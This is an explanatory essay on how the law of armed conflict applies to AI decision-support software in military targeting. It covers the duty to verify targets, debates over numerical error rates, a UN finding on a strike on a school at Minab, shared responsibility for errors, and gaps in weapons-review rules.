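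### Why no percentage is enough

A well-calibrated system might give two objects the same 90% probability of being military. One is a vehicle that seems to be firing rockets at friendly troops. The other is the convoy, which threatens nobody at the moment and which a drone could follow for another ten minutes. The duty to verify is much more demanding for the convoy because further checking would have so little downside.

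The states that drafted the protocol generally understood "feasible" to mean practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf concludes that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missing real targets.

The benefit of improving the system depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose better features would halve the errors but delay the system by a month. If 200 of every 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, the improvement removes 100 of them. If only 10 are wrong, it removes five. An army might have to accept the delay in the first case but not in the second. It can't judge this without knowing the error rate, so Wolf's first precaution is to measure it. If the rate is extremely high and the operators don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

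Wolf also argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to choosing the software and its features, classifying each person and finding the right person. Careful work at one stage would be worthless if an army could lawfully be careless at the next. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similarly broad view, holding that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. By that standard, the duty includes maintaining a target database, even though the people updating it are not planning a particular attack.

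This account requires numbers that armed forces rarely have, and the commander who wants a faster system may also be the one who estimates the disadvantages of slowing it down. It is still useful because it shifts attention away from the last person to approve a target. That officer may have no feasible way to verify a name in 20 seconds, but whoever set the time limit could have chosen a different one.

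### Whether numbers help or displace judgement

The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett are much more doubtful about such calculations. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), they point out that a strike counts as precise if it hits what the crew aimed at, even if that was the wrong convoy. They argue that people tend to see a machine's output as neutral and therefore challenge it less. They also argue that proportionality depends on context and can't be reduced to a quantity.

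Suppose a headquarters lets an officer approve an attack on a launcher if software predicts fewer than five civilian deaths. The software predicts four, and the officer approves without asking whether destroying the launcher today justifies four deaths, or whether the street would be empty in an hour. In law, the question about the street comes first, because proportionality concerns the harm that remains after all feasible precautions. Dorsey and Moffett fear that states already go straight to the proportionality assessment and accept some civilian harm, because verification takes longer.

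They also cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran as a reason to question claims of precision. This is weaker evidence, because the total doesn't separate AI-assisted strikes from others or show how many people would have died with slower methods. Their argument about judgement doesn't depend on the figure. But the experiments with military personnel described earlier suggest that people may defer to software but won't always do so.

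Others argue that commanders need information to follow these rules, and that software can give them more of it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. It could also leave staff more time for difficult judgements, and Wolf argues that it need not make more mistakes than people do.

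Faster checks could raise the legal standard. A commander may be able to argue that comparing 1,000 target records with public business listings isn't feasible before an urgent operation if the work takes analysts several weeks. That argument is very hard to make when software can do the comparison in a few minutes.

The two sides are partly discussing different questions. A measured error rate helps to answer the factual question of whether a truck carries soldiers, but better measurement can't settle whether four deaths would be excessive, because that is a value judgment. Numbers seem most useful for verifying targets and most likely to mislead in judgments of proportionality. Even in verification, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

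### The UN finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack on the school at Minab. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs to convict. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that American forces had not adequately verified their intelligence, updated their target data or confirmed that the building was a military objective. In effect, the mission found that the United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target. It also said the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use.

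The investigators considered this worse than negligence. They concluded that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States had intentionally targeted the school building. "Intentionally" here means that the missiles hit the building they were meant to hit, not that anyone chose it because it was a school.

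The mission reached a similar conclusion about a sports centre in Lamerd, where an attack killed or injured 22 civilians. US Central Command had said in March that its forces launched no strikes into the city that day.

Voice of America's Ukrainian service reports that White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as unserious and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A State Department official said that the United States had left the council and did not consider the report's conclusions credible, but that protecting civilians was of the highest importance. Neither addressed how American forces had verified the target. The mission said it had asked the US government for information and meetings in June and received no answer.

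The mission therefore has stronger evidence about what the school looked like than about what American officers knew. It also reports that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. According to leaks from the Pentagon's own inquiry, the cause was instead an outdated database entry. Both accounts could be true if the intelligence placed the commander somewhere in the compound and the database still listed the school as part of it.

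Whether the strike was a war crime depends heavily on state of mind. A Just Security article published before the mission reported argued that a database mistake would fall well short of the Rome Statute's crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects. The statute, which created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States is not a party to it. The mission later found that US forces had recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, but lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make such an attack a war crime. Commanders were reportedly warned that their target data was old, which makes recklessness more plausible, but the warnings were about the whole list rather than this building.

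### Who is responsible for a shared error

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, however many offices contributed to a mistake. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Assigning responsibility to individuals is harder because each person may have caused only part of the error.

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide on an attack. Just Security argues that targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander who approves the target all share the duty to check it, even though the Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for its own data. Dorsey and Moffett add that relying on AI doesn't absolve a commander. A commander can't be expected to recalculate every score, but can ask who tested the scoring rule and how old the evidence is.

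For an American officer, the likeliest criminal charge after a mistake like the one at Minab may be dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. Just Security notes that a prosecutor would only have to prove that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, not that the officer meant to hit a school. But the prosecutor must connect the neglect to a particular person, which is difficult if six people each relied on somebody else's check. Article 92 also covers only uniformed personnel, so it wouldn't apply to a civilian who maintained the database.

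A software supplier is further removed, since it normally doesn't plan attacks or decide on them. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data behind targets. That would be a less complete answer if the supplier had built the faulty part, such as an update that swapped the weights for vehicle count and weapon type. The army would still have had a duty to test the update, and the supplier's liability might depend mostly on its contract.

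Blanchard and Bruun describe this as the "many hands problem", in which designers, developers and users all shape what a system does. Decision-support software makes the problem worse because staff can use it at several stages before an attack, and an early output may be hard to trace by the time someone approves the target. A log of who supplied, changed and relied on each item would make responsibility easier to assign and would protect people from blame for errors they could not have seen.

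### Software that only recommends

The duty to verify applies to the convoy whether an officer picks it from a list or an autonomous weapon selects it. The gap is in the additional rules on how states review, test and approve a system before use.

Article 36 of the protocol requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Autonomous weapons clearly need one, but Blanchard and Bruun found it less clear whether decision support systems do, particularly when they are software within a larger system. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that states should review such software if they build it into a weapon platform or if it influences how they use weapons. A program that ranks targets seems to meet the second condition, but states have not settled whether it needs a review.

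American policy draws a similar line. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also covers weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, including their functions for identifying and prioritising targets. But it governs weapon systems, so a separate platform that puts the convoy first on a list, for an officer who then sends an aircraft, appears to fall outside it. Other Pentagon rules on testing and targeting still apply. A US-led political declaration of November 2023 covers decision support, but it isn't legally binding.

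The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is also hard to draw in practice. A Patriot battery's operator decides whether to fire in manual mode, but the battery can engage a target by itself in automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a system's category can therefore depend on how an army uses it. If operators approve every recommendation without examining it, a decision-support system becomes, in effect, an autonomous weapon.

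International talks have focused on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has met since 2016 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but its mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapon systems. Discussions in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee and at a series of international summits on military AI are broader, but as of June 2025 no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision-support systems.

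Blanchard and Bruun set out three options. States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise but might overload the discussion or narrow it to the software most like a weapon. They could start a separate process, which would take time and might produce rules that conflict with those for weapons. Or they could rely on general principles for military AI, which would be flexible but probably too vague to deal with particular risks. Blanchard and Bruun don't choose between these, though they recommend that states consider a dedicated process.

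A US Senate committee has approved a repository of failures and near misses, which would help whichever option states choose but would record errors only after they happened. A requirement to test any software that can put people or objects on a target list, whether or not it can fire, would apply before operators used the software.
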